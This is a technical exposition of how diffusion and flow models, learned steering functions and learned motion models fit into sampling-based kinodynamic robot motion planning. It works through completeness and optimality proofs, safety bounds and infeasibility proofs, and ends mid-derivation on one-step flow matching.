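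Suppose a car drives at a constant 5 m/s and has a minimum turning radius of 5 m. This model, called a Dubins car, has a state (x, y, θ) made up of its position and heading. It moves according to dx/dt = 5 cos θ, dy/dt = 5 sin θ and dθ/dt = u, where the turn rate u is at most 1 rad/s in either direction. The collision check models the car as a disc 1.8 m across. The car must turn left from one street into another, both 4 m wide, and a network proposes a path down the middle of both streets with a right-angled corner where they meet. The disc has at least 1.1 m to spare all along this path, so it passes the collision check.

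### When the network proposes states

Suppose the network outputs a position and heading for every 0.1 s. At the corner, the heading changes by 90 degrees, or 1.57 rad, from one state to the next. The car can turn only 0.1 rad in that time, so no permitted control produces this step.

*DDAT* (Bouvier, Ryu and colleagues, 2025) defines a sequence of states as admissible if some sequence of permitted controls produces it exactly. Each state must then lie in the reachable set of the previous state, which is the set of states the robot can get to from there in one time step. For the car, this set is a short curve in a three-dimensional space, because the only control is a single number, u. Diffusion and flow models normally draw from a continuous distribution over the whole space, so a sample has zero probability of landing exactly on the curve. Training can bring the samples closer to the curve,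 but it doesn't make them admissible.

Diffusion planners that predict states can return trajectories the robot can't follow. According to Bouvier and colleagues, this has mostly confined them to fully actuated robots, such as robot arms, whose motors can push them in any direction. On other robots, the usual approach is to generate a new trajectory every few time steps, because the robot doesn't end up where the previous one predicted. Researchers still predict states because sequences of controls are less smooth and vary more, which makes them harder for a network to learn.

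One repair is to move each predicted state to the nearest point that the robot can reach from the state before it. Bouvier and colleagues do this with a simulator whose equations they treat as unknown. At each step, their algorithm simulates the extreme controls (full left and full right for the car), takes the convex hull of the resulting states, and replaces the predicted state with the nearest point of the hull. For the car, the hull is a straight line whose middle is 0.8 mm from the true curve of reachable states, so the error in one step is small. For a legged robot, a foot that may or may not hit the ground can make the reachable set non-convex, so the nearest point of the hull may be a state the robot can't reach.

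The repair also accounts for only one step at a time. Bouvier and colleagues show a simulated hopping robot whose repaired trajectory drifts far from the prediction, although another admissible trajectory stays much closer to it. They reduce the drift by also pulling each state towards a reference trajectory. *Joint Model-based Model-free Diffusion for Planning with Constraints* (2025) argues against planners that make such repairs during denoising, because an early sample is mostly noise and should look infeasible, so forcing it to obey the dynamics works against denoising. Some of these planners also use linearised dynamics, so the result obeys only an approximation of the model.

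### When a steering function joins the states

Suppose the planner calls a steering function to find a motion from the corner, with the car pointing along the first street, to a point 0.5 m up the second street, with the car pointing along that street. The shortest motion the car can make is 32 m long. It consists of a short left turn, most of a full circle to the right, and another short left turn. This motion obeys the dynamics, but it needs a space 10 m wide, so the collision checker rejects it.

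If the two states are 5 m before the corner and 5 m after it, the shortest motion is a quarter circle. Along it, the disc overlaps the building on the inside of the bend by 14 cm, so the checker rejects this edge too. If the car drives half a metre nearer the outer wall in both streets, the same quarter circle clears the building by 56 cm. The car can therefore make the turn, but the planner has to sample states off the network's path.

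Simulating forward is easy because the controls determine the end state. Steering has to find the controls that reach a given end state, which is called a two-point boundary value problem. The Dubins car has an exact solution because its shortest paths consist of at most three pieces, each either a straight line or the tightest possible left or right turn. Software can compute the six possible combinations and take the shortest. *State Supervised Steering Function for Sampling-based Kinodynamic Planning* (Atreya and Biswas, 2022) says that most robots have no such formula and need a slow numerical solver. *RRT-CoLearn* (Wolfslag, Bharatheesha and colleagues, 2017) describes the general problem as NP-hard.

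RRT* needs a steering function because it rewires edges between existing vertices. *Asymptotically Optimal Sampling-based Kinodynamic Planning* (2014) introduced SST, a planner that improves its paths using only forward propagation.

### When the network proposes controls

A network that proposes turn rates would have to output 15.7 rad/s for 0.1 s to turn the car 90 degrees at the corner. The planner cuts this to the limit of 1 rad/s, so the simulated car turns 6 degrees and continues towards the outer wall, and the checker rejects the edge. A full left turn that starts 5 m before the corner gives the quarter circle that clips the building. The same turn from half a metre further out passes the check, and the planner adds it to the tree.

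The planner must enforce the robot's limits, since a diffusion or flow model can output any number. It can only enforce limits that are in its model of the robot. The Dubins car model lets the steering go from straight ahead to full lock instantly. If a real car takes half a second to do this at 5 m/s, it travels 2.5 m in the meantime. Hassidof and colleagues use a car model with the steering angle as part of the state and the steering rate as a control, so the wheels turn gradually.

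Simulation also adds its own error. The simplest method, Euler's, computes the direction of motion once per step and holds it until the next. With 16 steps of about 0.1 s, the simulated quarter circle swings too wide and ends 35 cm from the correct point. It clears the building by 3 cm, but the exact arc overlaps the building by 14 cm, so the checker would pass a motion that collides. With steps of 0.01 s, the simulated arc stays close enough to the exact one for the checker to find the collision. Higher-order integration methods reach the same accuracy with fewer steps.

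### How DiTree builds an edge

DiTree, in which a network proposes the controls, builds each edge in six steps.

1. Select a vertex as RRT does.
2. Cut out the part of the obstacle map around that vertex, and express both this local map and the target relative to the robot's own position and heading.
3. Give the network the robot's state, the target and the local map, and sample a sequence of controls.
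4. Simulate the sequence, applying each control for a short fixed time.
5. Cut out a new local map around the state reached, sample more controls and continue, until the edge has its full length.
6. Check the simulated trajectory for collisions, and add it to the tree or discard it.

Because of step 2, a left turn into a side street gives the network the same input wherever it is on the map, so training doesn't have to cover every layout. The target is always the goal during training. During planning, DiTree uses the goal as the target for most edges and a random state for the rest, so that the tree explores.

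A longer edge covers more ground, but a single collision makes the whole edge unusable. Hassidof and colleagues compared fixed edge lengths of 32, 64 and 128 controls with random and gradually shrinking lengths, and 64 did slightly better than the others. They also found that a single denoising step gave the best overall results. Planners that execute the network's output directly usually need several steps to get good enough controls, but DiTree can use cruder ones because it discards any edge that collides. Hassidof and colleagues prove that DiTree is probabilistically complete, provided the network has full support.

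For their experiments on a real car, they smoothed the finished trajectories with a cubic spline. The smoothed curve no longer comes from simulated controls, so nothing guarantees that the car can follow it exactly. They also kept the default parameters of the car model instead of measuring their own car, so even the unsmoothed trajectories obeyed the dynamics of a slightly different vehicle.

### Learned steering functions

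Atreya and Biswas trained a network to replace the slow solver in steering. The network takes the current state and the target state and outputs a control. The planner holds this control for a fixed time, simulates the result with the known equations of motion, and calls the network again. The training data came from an optimal-control solver, but copying its controls worked badly because the controls that reach a target fastest often jump from one extreme to the other. Atreya and Biswas instead trained the network to output controls that lead to the same states as the solver's, since those states change smoothly.

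The resulting motion usually ends near the target but not exactly on it. S3F-RRT* accepts the motion if it ends within a tolerance of the target, and stores the state that the simulation reached. A poor network misses the tolerance more often, but the edges in the tree still obey the model. If the planner stored the target instead, each edge could end with a small jump that no control produces.

Rewiring takes more care because when a vertex gets a parent that gives it a better path, the new motion ends at a slightly different state, and every later edge on that branch then starts in the wrong place. S3F-RRT* re-simulates the stored controls of all the descendants from the shifted state and deletes any part of the branch that now collides.

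*RL-RRT* (2019) steers with a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Wolfslag and colleagues learned the steering controls together with the distance measure that selects the nearest vertex, and planned a pendulum swing-up about ten times faster.

### Learned motion models

The discussion so far assumes the motion model is correct. If the model is a neural network, a motion can satisfy it exactly and still be impossible for the robot. A learned model may be accurate near its training data but badly wrong elsewhere, and a planner searching for a short path may favor regions where the error makes a shortcut seem possible.

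Small errors also accumulate. *SAD-Flower* (2025), a flow matching planner with a learned motion model, bounds the gap between the predicted and the true trajectory. If the model is off by at most ζ in each step, and one step can enlarge an existing gap by a factor of at most L, then the gap after H steps is at most ζ(L^H − 1)/(L − 1). With ζ = 1 cm and L = 1.05, the bound is 2.1 m after 50 steps and 26 m after 100, which is more room than a planner can leave around every obstacle.

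Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, deal with both problems by planning only where they can bound the model's error, and by correcting the robot at every step. Their bound is

ε = L·b + e,

where e is the largest error on the training points in the region, b is the largest distance from any point of the region to the nearest training point, and L is a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the error can change with distance. (A "point" here is a state together with a control.) In their one-dimensional example, L = 0.19, b = 0.36 and e = 0.12, so ε = 0.19.

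The region consists of all points within a radius r of the training data. The planner is a kinodynamic RRT that accepts a control only if the point is within r − ε of a training point, which leaves a margin of ε for the model's error. During execution, the robot arrives within ε of the planned state, then computes a new control that, according to the learned model, leads from its actual state to the next planned state. The model's error is again at most ε, so the robot arrives within ε of that state too. By induction, it never strays more than ε from the plan, however long the plan is. The planner must keep a ball of radius ε around each planned state clear of obstacles, and check in advance that the correcting control exists and is within the limits.

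The correction works only if the robot has at least as many controls as state variables. An arm that takes velocity commands qualifies. The car in the street doesn't, because it has one control and three state variables. The quadrotor in the experiments qualifies because its model has six controls for six state variables, but a real quadrotor has only four motors.

Within these limits, the method worked well in simulation. The quadrotor followed 500 plans around obstacles without a collision. On a seven-joint arm, the largest tracking error was 0.038, within the bound of 0.111. Plans from an ordinary RRT with a learned model led to errors of up to 1.265. The ordinary RRT planned about nine times faster on the arm, and Knuth and colleagues suspect that it was faster because it exploited the model's errors.

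### What the probabilities refer to

The true value of L is unknown, so Knuth and colleagues estimate it from samples, along with two similar constants for the learned model. They choose each estimate so that it is high enough with probability ρ, which makes all three high enough with probability ρ³, or about 93% for their ρ of 0.975. If all three are high enough, every plan that passes the checks is safe, but if any one is too low, the guarantee fails for every plan. The 93% is therefore the probability that the guarantee holds at all, not the fraction of plans that are safe. The 97.5% for each estimate is also strictly valid only as the number of samples behind it goes to infinity.

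More recent work often uses conformal prediction, which makes no assumption about the shape of the error distribution. The engineer collects errors on a calibration set and sets a bound that covers slightly more than a fraction 1 − α of them. A new error from the same source then falls within this bound with probability at least 1 − α.

*Safety Beyond the Training Data* (Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou, 2026) uses a weighted version, in which nearby calibration points count for more, so that the robot can leave the region around its data. Its planner is an optimiser that replans at every step, with wider margins where the estimated model error is larger. In simulation, a quadcopter with a learned model succeeded in 8 of 10 runs, compared with 4 of 10 for the same kind of planner without margins. The guarantee covers a 15-step horizon with a probability of 90%, minus a penalty for distance from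 the data. The penalty depends on how quickly the error distribution changes from place to place, which the user has to assume. Each replan also lowers the guaranteed probability by at least 0.67 percentage points, so after 150 replans it is zero, even without the penalty.

In *Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances*, Gracia, Ho and colleagues (2026) keep the tree planner and learn the effect of random disturbances from recorded trajectories. Their method applies to systems with linear or linearisable dynamics. The learned description of the disturbed motion is correct with high confidence, and if it is correct, the risk of a collision stays below a chosen limit.

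*Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros, 2026) presents a method that works with any planner. Calibration uses 100 whole planning problems, measuring in each how far the true robot strays from the predicted trajectory, and gives a conformal bound on that deviation. The planner then uses the imperfect model as usual, but with the obstacles enlarged and the goal shrunk by the bound. On a simulated quadrotor with a learned model and random disturbances, about 55% of ordinary RRT plans succeeded when executed. With the bound set for 90%, all of the returned plans succeeded, though the planner found a plan less often.

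| Work | Where the planner may go | What the probability refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Knuth and colleagues | Near the training data | Three estimated constants, and so all plans together |
| Srinivasan and colleagues | Beyond the data, with wider margins | One horizon, with less certainty after each replan |
| Natraj and colleagues | Anywhere outside the enlarged obstacles | A new problem from the same source as the calibration problems |

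Natraj and colleagues stress that their guarantee is an average over problems. A 90% guarantee would still hold if the robot failed every time on one kind of problem that made up a tenth of the total. The average also includes problems for which the planner returns no plan. If the planner returns plans for only half of all problems, up to 20% of those plans could fail without breaking the guarantee.

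The guarantee holds for any sampler only if the calibration covers the worst deviation over every control sequence that solves the problem in the model. No one can test them all, so Natraj and colleagues use ten sequences per problem, all from a kinodynamic RRT with random controls. A learned sampler would propose different sequences, perhaps with faster driving and harder turns, and the robot might deviate more on those. An engineer who replaces the random controls with a network should therefore recalibrate with sequences from that network.

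## Will the planner still find a path if some samples stay uniform?

Yes, the planner will find a path if it has unlimited time and a path exists with some clearance. A planner that draws a fixed share of its samples uniformly from the whole space stays probabilistically complete, even if the network's samples are useless. The proof for RRT gives an estimate of how long the search may take. In a seven-dimensional example, that estimate is trillions of iterations, so a planner with a tenth of a second to search still depends on the network.

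### Covering a path with balls

Kleinbort and colleagues prove that the geometric RRT, the version without dynamics, is complete. They cover a path with small balls and show that the tree can always move from one ball to the next. Suppose a path of length L leads to the centre of the goal region. Let ν be the smallest of the path's clearance, the goal region's radius and the tree's step length. They mark points x₀, x₁, …, x_m along the path, ν/5 apart, so m = 5L/ν, and draw a ball of radius ν/5 around each.

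Once the tree has a vertex in ball i, any sample that lands in ball i + 1 becomes a new vertex. This holds even when the vertex nearest to the sample, which is the one RRT extends, lies outside ball i. The proof uses three distances.

1. The sample is at most 2ν/5 from xᵢ, since it lies within ν/5 of the next point, which is itself at most ν/5 from xᵢ.
2. The known vertex in ball i is at most 3ν/5 from the sample, so the nearest vertex is no further away than that.
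3. The nearest vertex is therefore at most 3ν/5 + 2ν/5 = ν from xᵢ.

The sample and the nearest vertex both lie in the ball of radius ν around xᵢ. This larger ball is free of obstacles because ν is no greater than the clearance, and it is convex, so the straight edge between the two points is collision-free. The edge is also shorter than the step length, so the tree reaches the sample.

The start lies in ball 0, so m successes bring the tree to the goal. If the space is a unit cube and the samples are uniform, each iteration succeeds with a probability of at least p, the volume of one small ball. Kleinbort and colleagues show that the probability of fewer than m successes in k iterations is at most

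(m/(m−1)!)·k^m·e^(−pk).

As k grows, the exponential shrinks faster than k^m grows, so the bound goes to zero, which proves completeness. One success takes 1/p iterations on average, so the tree needs at most m/p iterations on average to reach the goal.

### Mixing in a network

The proof uses uniform sampling only to calculate p. For any other sampler, p is the probability that a sample lands in the ball it is least likely to hit, and the rest of the proof stays the same. If the planner draws each sample from a network with probability λ and uniformly otherwise, the probability of landing in any given ball is at least 1 − λ times what it would be under uniform sampling.

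The network's extra vertices don't invalidate the proof, because the three distances hold for whichever vertex is nearest. The network can also adapt to the growing tree, provided every iteration has the same chance of a uniform draw. A similar argument applies to the learned filter of Zhang and colleagues. If the filter accepts every sample with probability at least *a*, the chance of a sample landing in each ball is at least *a* times what it would be under uniform sampling.

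The uniform samples must cover the whole space. If a planner draws them only from a tube around the network's suggested path, none can land in a ball outside the tube. The uniform share also mustn't shrink too fast. If iteration k is uniform with probability 1/k, the planner draws only about 14 uniform samples in its first million iterations, but the number keeps growing and the planner stays complete. With probability 1/k², it draws fewer than two on average in an infinite run and loses the guarantee. Ichter and colleagues suggest avoiding this problem by starting with mostly learned samples and increasing the uniform share as the search goes on.

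Newer generative models fit into the same scheme. *Contact-Aware Diffusion Sampling for RRT-Based Manipulation* (Lee and Cho, 2025) uses a diffusion model to propose the direction and length of the tree's next step, and keeps a share of uniform samples to preserve completeness.

### What the guarantee is worth within a time limit

For a path of length L = 1 in a unit cube, with ν = 0.1, there are m = 50 balls to reach, each with a radius of 0.02. In two dimensions, a uniform sample lands in a given ball with probability p = 0.00126, so m/p is about 40,000 iterations. In seven dimensions, p is 6 × 10⁻¹² and m/p is about 8 × 10¹². The table compares uniform sampling with three mixtures in which half the samples come from a network.

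| Sampler | Average iterations, 2 dimensions | Average iterations, 7 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform only | 40,000 | 8 × 10¹² |
| Half from a network that never hits a ball | 80,000 | 1.7 × 10¹³ |
| Half from a network that spreads its samples evenly over the 50 balls | 4,700 | 5,000 |
| Half from a network that covers 49 balls and never hits the other | 6,100 | 3.3 × 10¹¹ |

A useless network only doubles the search time. With a good network, the number of dimensions is almost irrelevant, because each ball gets a fiftieth of the network's samples however small the ball is. If the network misses even one ball, only uniform samples can land in it, which takes about 1,600 extra iterations in two dimensions and 330 billion in seven.

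If each iteration takes 10 microseconds, a planner can run 10,000 iterations within a 100 ms limit. In two dimensions, uniform sampling would then produce about 13 of the 50 successes, and the mixture with a good network would produce more than 100. In seven dimensions, if the network misses one ball, the chance that a uniform sample hits it within the limit is about one in 33 million. Whether the planner finds a path in time then depends almost entirely on the network, although the planner is still probabilistically complete.

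These figures are upper limits, and real searches are usually much faster because the tree can reach the goal without passing through these particular balls. For a six-joint arm, the same L and ν would give about 1.5 × 10¹¹ iterations, or more than two weeks at 10 microseconds each, but the classical planner in Ghafarian Tamizi's tests averaged only 0.7 s with such an arm. The printed formula is even looser. In the two-dimensional example with uniform samples, its bound on the probability of failure stays above 1, and so gives no information, until about 401,000 iterations, then falls below 1% at about 406,000. Calculated directly, the probability of 50 successes reaches 99% within 54,000 iterations.

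The proof also depends on clearance. Gammell and Strub (2021), in *Asymptotically Optimal Sampling-Based Motion Planning Methods*, note that a sampling planner has zero probability of solving a problem if no solution has any clearance. The same difficulty arises when the task restricts the robot to a thin slice of its configuration space, for example when an arm must keep a cup exactly upright. Uniform samples from the full space almost never meet this condition, so they don't help, whatever their share. The planner must draw its samples from the slice, for instance by projecting them onto it.

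### When the robot has dynamics

A kinodynamic tree makes more random choices, and the completeness proof depends on all of them. Kleinbort and colleagues assume the following.

- A small change in the state or the control changes the robot's motion by a proportionally small amount. Formally, the equation of motion is Lipschitz continuous, with constants Kₓ for the state and K_u for the control.
- Some solution has positive clearance, and its control is constant over each of a finite number of time intervals.
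- The planner draws the target state, the control and the duration at random. The maximum duration is positive and stays the same as the search goes on.

Their proof again leads the tree from ball to ball, but the 2018 text contains an error. The text requires 2δ/5 − ε − e^(Kₓτ)·δ to be positive for some short duration τ, which is impossible because e^(Kₓτ) is at least 1. The vertex the planner selects may be as far as δ from the trajectory, and a short motion isn't guaranteed to bring the tree back to within 2δ/5 of it.

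Letting the balls grow along the trajectory repairs the proof. Suppose the tree has a vertex within rᵢ of the trajectory's state xᵢ.

1. If the random target state lands within a small distance s of xᵢ, the nearest vertex is within rᵢ + 2s of xᵢ.
2. If the random control and duration are also close to the trajectory's own, the new vertex ends up only slightly more than e^(Kₓτ)·(rᵢ + 2s) from the next state. Call this distance rᵢ₊₁.
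3. The tree starts exactly on the trajectory, so r₀ = 0, and the number of steps is fixed. With small enough tolerances, the last radius is still below δ.

Each step has a positive probability, so counting successes works as before, but the bound is much weaker because an early deviation can grow by a factor of e^(Kₓt) over a trajectory of duration t. If Kₓ is 1 per second and the trajectory lasts 5 s, this factor is 148, so the first balls must be more than a hundred times smaller than the clearance.

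To keep its completeness guarantee, a planner that samples from a network must run some iterations in which the target state, the control and the duration are all random. If it draws half its target states from one network and, independently, half its controls from another, only a quarter of its iterations are fully random. DiTree takes all its controls from a network, so its completeness proof needs the network to have full support.

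Choosing target states at random does not by itself guarantee that the planner will find a path. The incomplete RRT variant that Kunz and Stilman studied in 2014 draws random targets, but it always uses the same time step and picks the control that brings the robot nearest to the target. According to Kleinbort and colleagues, Kunz and Stilman found a robotic system on which this variant never succeeds, because it can reach only some of the states the robot can reach. At each vertex, it uses only controls that are the best choice for some target that selects the vertex. Choosing at random from a finite set of controls restores completeness, even with a fixed time step, but makes the search less efficient. A network that always outputs its single best control may fail in the same way as Kunz and Stilman's variant, so the planner should sometimes choose a random control instead.

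Steering functions can cause a similar failure. In *Completeness of Randomized Kinodynamic Planners with State-based Steering* (2015), an RRT quickly found solutions with one method of interpolating between states but could not find any with standard Bézier curves, which lack a property called second-order continuity. A learned steering function could have this weakness too, and more uniform samples would not fix it.

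### Does the cost still converge to the optimum?

Ichter and colleagues state that completeness and asymptotic optimality carry over to their mixture if the theorems use the number of uniform samples, (1 − λ)N, in place of the total number, N. For a roadmap with a fixed connection radius, this is because adding learned samples removes no vertices or edges. Adding 5,000 learned samples to a roadmap built from 5,000 uniform ones can therefore only shorten the best path or leave it unchanged.

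PRM* needs more care because its connection radius shrinks as samples are added. *Sample Complexity of Probabilistic Roadmaps via ε-nets* (Tsao, Solovey and Pavone, 2019) reviews the known conditions for n uniform samples in d dimensions. PRM* is asymptotically optimal if the radius is at least γ·(log n/n)^(1/d), where γ is a large enough constant. If the radius is below a smaller threshold, proportional to (1/n)^(1/d), the roadmap fails even with unlimited samples.

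If the software puts the total N into this formula, the learned samples shrink the radius without helping to cover the space. The uniform samples may then be too far apart to connect. The simplest fix is to calculate the radius from the number of uniform samples. The engineer can also multiply γ by (1/(1 − λ))^(1/d). For λ = 0.5, this factor is 1.41 in two dimensions and 1.10 in seven. For λ = 0.9, it is 3.2 and 1.4. A larger radius adds edges to check, especially where the learned samples are dense.

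If the planner connects each sample to its k nearest neighbours instead, extra samples can remove edges. A dense cluster of learned samples around a uniform sample may supply all k of its neighbours and so remove its edge to the next uniform sample. The new roadmap then no longer contains the old one, so the simple argument fails.

The argument doesn't apply directly to RRT* either, although Ichter and colleagues include it among the planners that can use their samples. In RRT*, a learned sample can change the position of every later vertex, so the mixed tree doesn't contain the tree that the uniform samples would have built alone. Completeness is easier to establish, since Kleinbort and colleagues say RRT* inherits it from RRT. A proof of optimality must cover the mixed sequence of samples.

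The optimal path usually touches obstacles, so even where the theorem applies, the planner has to approach it through paths with less and less clearance. Gammell and Strub note that no sampling planner can be expected to find the exact optimum in a finite number of iterations, and that asymptotic optimality doesn't determine how fast the solution improves. Differences in convergence rate can change the results by orders of magnitude.

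### Guarantees for a finite number of samples

A roadmap built from a fixed number of samples can be guaranteed to contain a solution if the samples cover the space densely enough. A set of samples is an α-net if every point of the free space is within α of a sample. *Towards Practical Finite Sample Bounds for Motion Planning in TAMP* (Shaw, Curtis and colleagues, 2024) uses a result by Tsao and colleagues that a roadmap built on an α-net with connection radius 4α contains a solution whenever some path has a clearance of 2α.

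To see why, we can place stops every 2α along the clear path and choose a sample within α of each one. Samples for neighbouring stops are at most 4α apart, so the planner tries to connect them. Each point on the resulting edge is within α of the straight line between the two stops, and each point on that line is within α of one of the stops. Every point on the edge is therefore within 2α of a stop, and there are no obstacles that close to the path.

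Tsao and colleagues calculate how many samples such a guarantee needs in a unit cube if the planner can place them deliberately.

| Clearance | Dimensions | Fewer samples than this cannot be enough | This many are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 82 | 20,411 |
| 0.1 | 6 | 4,313 | 6.4 million |
| 0.05 | 4 | 2,983 | 410,000 |
| 0.05 | 6 | 786,000 | 567 million |

These sample counts guarantee only that the planner finds some path. Guaranteeing a path at most twice as long as the shortest one with clearance 0.1 raises the sufficient number of samples in six dimensions from 6.4 million to 42 million. A five-dimensional maze with passages 0.01 wide requires at least 9.2 billion samples, and Tsao and colleagues note that modern computers can't store a graph of this size.

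The lower limits apply to a single set of samples that must work for every arrangement of obstacles. A network that takes the map as input can place its samples differently for each problem, so it may succeed with far fewer, but nothing guarantees a path when it places them badly. A planner can use the learned samples and keep the guarantee if it builds the roadmap on a fixed net, adds the learned samples to it, and keeps the connection radius that the net requires.

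Shaw and colleagues extend the guarantee to random samples. Let P be the probability that a uniform sample lands in a given ball of radius α. In d dimensions, n samples form an α-net with probability at least 1 − γ (here γ is the permitted failure probability) if n is at least as large as both

(4/P)·log₂(2/γ) and (8d/P)·log₂(13/P).

For a mixture, (1 − λ)P replaces P, so with λ = 0.5 the first number doubles and the second slightly more than doubles.

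Shaw and colleagues tightened this bound numerically and tested it on two boxes joined by a narrow hallway. In two dimensions with a clearance of 0.125, a roadmap with 1,000 samples found a way through in all 100 runs, but the bound required 105,000. In six dimensions with a clearance of 0.25, 1,000 samples worked in 83% of runs, but the bound required 221 billion. Much of this gap arises because the bound requires samples to cover both boxes densely, while the planner needs them mainly in the hallway. They call the bound too loose for practical use. They also tried to extend it to roadmaps with k nearest neighbours, but the proof required two conditions that cannot both hold.

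Path length also has finite-sample bounds. *Sampling-based Roadmap Planners are Probably Near-Optimal after Finite Computation* (Dobson, Moustakides and Bekris, 2014) bounds the probability that a PRM* path is within a chosen factor of the best path with a given clearance.

### When no path exists

When a planner runs out of time, an engineer can conclude only that certain paths are unlikely to exist. In the two-dimensional example, if there were a path with L = 1 and ν = 0.1, the planner would have succeeded within 54,000 uniform iterations with 99% probability. A longer or narrower path could still exist. If a roadmap on a deterministic net contains no solution, however, Tsao and colleagues' theorem rules out every path with the clearance for which the net was designed.

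This matters most in task and motion planning, where a robot must choose a sequence of actions and find a motion for each. If the robot cannot reach a cup behind a box, it should move the box first instead of spending longer searching for a path.

A program can prove that no path exists by finding a closed surface that separates the start from the goal and lies entirely inside the obstacle region. Suppose the disc robot in the divided room had a radius of 0.6 m instead of 0.3 m. It would be too wide for the 1 m gap, and thickening the wall by 0.6 m on each side would close the gap. A curve along the middle of the thickened wall and back around the edge of the room would then prove that the disc can't get through.

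Li and Dantam (2021), in *Learning Proofs of Motion Planning Infeasibility*, use machine learning to find the surface and geometry to check it.

1. Grow one tree from the start and another from the goal.
2. Train a classifier f that is positive on one tree and negative on the other. The surface where f = 0 separates them.
3. Find points on this surface. If any are collision-free, the surface has a hole. Add those points to the trees where possible and train again.
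4. Divide the surface into flat facets and check that each lies entirely inside the obstacle region. If they all do, report that no path exists.

The search for a path continues in parallel, so the program ends with either a path or a proof that none exists. The classifier is a support vector machine, and Li and Dantam deliberately overfit it because it must separate the two trees without error. A poor classifier makes the program repeat steps 2 and 3 but can't produce a false proof if the check in step 4 is exact. Li and Dantam also showed that when no path exists, the learned surface converges to a valid proof exponentially fast as the number of configurations grows.

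The check in step 4 uses numerical optimisation to estimate how far a colliding configuration is from the nearest free one. Li and Dantam found this reliable for robot arms but did not prove that it always works. If the optimiser misses the nearest free configuration, it overestimates the distance, and the check could pass a facet with a hole in it. *An Incremental Sampling and Segmentation-Based Approach for Motion Planning Infeasibility* (2025) lists the dependence on numerical optimisation among the method's limitations.

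The 2021 experiments covered arms with three and four joints. *Scaling Motion Planning Infeasibility Proofs* (Li and Dantam, 2024) moved the triangulation and collision checks to a graphics processor. With five joints, proofs averaged 8 s in one scene and 22 s in another. With six joints, they took just under a minute in both scenes. But this version tests only the points where the surface crosses the edges of a fine triangulation, so it could miss a small hole between those points, much as a sampled edge check can miss a thin obstacle.

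An infeasibility proof also requires any simplified robot model to fit inside the real robot. A model that encloses the robot is safe for collision checking, but in an infeasibility proof it could close a gap that the real robot fits through. Li and Dantam's 2024 paper represents the robot with spheres, but describes them as enclosing in one place and inscribing in another.

*Towards Kinematic Actionable Infeasibility Detection in Motion Planning* (Rath, Jindal and Thomas, 2026) traces the boundary of the obstacle region directly instead of learning a surface. This also identifies which obstacles block the way, so a task planner can choose which ones to try moving. The method took seconds for four joints and less than four minutes for five. Its certificates depend on the tracing resolution, and a coarse setting may miss a narrow passage.

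Both methods account for obstacles but not dynamics. If a corner is wide enough for a car's body but too tight for its turning circle, neither method can prove that the car can't get round it.

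## Does a diffusion or flow model reach every region on its own?

A uniform sampler can land in any region, but a diffusion or flow model can do so only under certain conditions on its solver, noise and training. At the extreme, a flow model that takes a single solver step returns almost the same controls whatever noise it starts from. DiTree's completeness theorem assumes that the network has full support, meaning that it can reach every region, but the argument for this assumption has gaps. Adding some noise or some uniform samples closes them.

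### DiTree's theorem

Hassidof and colleagues assume that the robot's equation of motion is Lipschitz continuous and that the problem has a solution with some clearance. Their theorem states that if the network has full support, DiTree finds a solution within k samples with probability at least 1 − a·e^(−bk), where a and b are positive constants. In the proof, these constants depend on the clearance and duration of the solution, although the theorem's wording suggests that one pair covers every problem. The dependence is necessary because narrower gaps take longer to find.

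The proof adapts the ball-covering argument for RRT. Once the tree has a vertex in one ball, an iteration reaches the next ball with probability at least pₓ·p_t·p_u, where

- pₓ is the chance of selecting a vertex in the current ball,
- p_t is the chance that the edge lasts about the right time, and
- p_u is the chance that the controls are close to those of the solution.

DiTree selects vertices as RRT does, and the proof assumes that it also draws durations as RRT does, so only p_u, the probability of drawing controls close enough to the solution's, changes. RRT holds one control for the whole edge, so only that control has to be close. DiTree draws a sequence of N controls, and all of them have to be close. The proof multiplies the N separate probabilities, which is correct only if the controls are independent, but a diffusion model draws them jointly. This is easy to fix, because it is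 enough that the whole sequence has a positive probability of being close, which is true if the model has full support over sequences.

### Two arguments for full support

Hassidof and colleagues argue that diffusion and flow models have full support. They give one argument for samplers that are deterministic after the first noise draw and another for samplers that keep adding noise during sampling.

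A deterministic sampler starts from Gaussian noise u₀ and follows a velocity v from t = 0 to t = 1. If v is smooth and Lipschitz continuous, each starting point leads to exactly one end point, and the map T from start to end is smooth and invertible "onto its image", the set of end points it actually reaches. For any small ball of controls, the starting points that T sends into the ball form an open set, and Gaussian noise has a positive probability of landing in any non-empty open set. Hassidof and colleagues conclude from this that the sampler can reach every ball.

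But if no starting point leads to the ball, the open set is empty and the probability is zero. For example, tanh is smooth and invertible onto its image, but it only takes values between −1 and 1. If the solver follows the velocity exactly, T covers the whole space, because we can follow the equation backwards from any end point to the noise that leads there.

Software takes a finite number of steps, usually with Euler's method, which replaces u by u + h·v(u, t) in a step of length h. If v has Lipschitz constant L and h·L is below 1, the step can reach every point w in the space. To find the u that it sends to w, we can start with any guess for u and repeatedly replace it by w − h·v(u, t), which converges because h·L is below 1. With longer steps, there may be no such u.

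The shrinking flow dx/dt = −x, an example in *Notes on Generative Modeling for Feedback Control and Planning* (Elamvazhuthi, 2026), shows how the length of the Euler steps can affect which regions a sampler reaches. The flow has Lipschitz constant 1. Following it exactly for one unit of time turns every x into about 0.37x, so Gaussian noise still covers the whole line. Two Euler steps of length 0.5 turn x into 0.25x, which also covers the whole line. One Euler step of length 1 turns every x into x − x = 0, so all samples land on a single point.

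A second, simpler argument is that if the sampler adds Gaussian noise in every direction at its last step, the result can land anywhere, whatever happened before. This argument fails if the sampler leaves out that noise to return a cleaner result. The output is then a fixed function of the previous state, and that function may not cover the space.

Hassidof and colleagues acknowledge that the noise can vanish in some methods, so they add a small amount of independent Gaussian noise to the finished sample. This gives every region a positive probability, regardless of the sampler or how many steps it takes.

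### A single step returns the average

DiTree's main experiments use flow matching with one solver step. For an ideally trained network, we can work out what that step returns.

1. For noise u₀ and an expert's control sequence u₁, the network learns to output u₁ − u₀ at the point u_t = (1 − t)u₀ + t·u₁.
2. Because training minimises the squared error, the best output is the average of u₁ − u₀ over all pairs with the same u_t and the same context (the robot's state, the target and the local map).
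3. At t = 0, u_t is just u₀. Training draws the noise independently of the expert's controls, so u₀ carries no information about u₁. The best output is therefore E[u₁ | context] − u₀, where E stands for the average.
4. One Euler step of length 1 adds this to u₀. The noise cancels, leaving E[u₁ | context].

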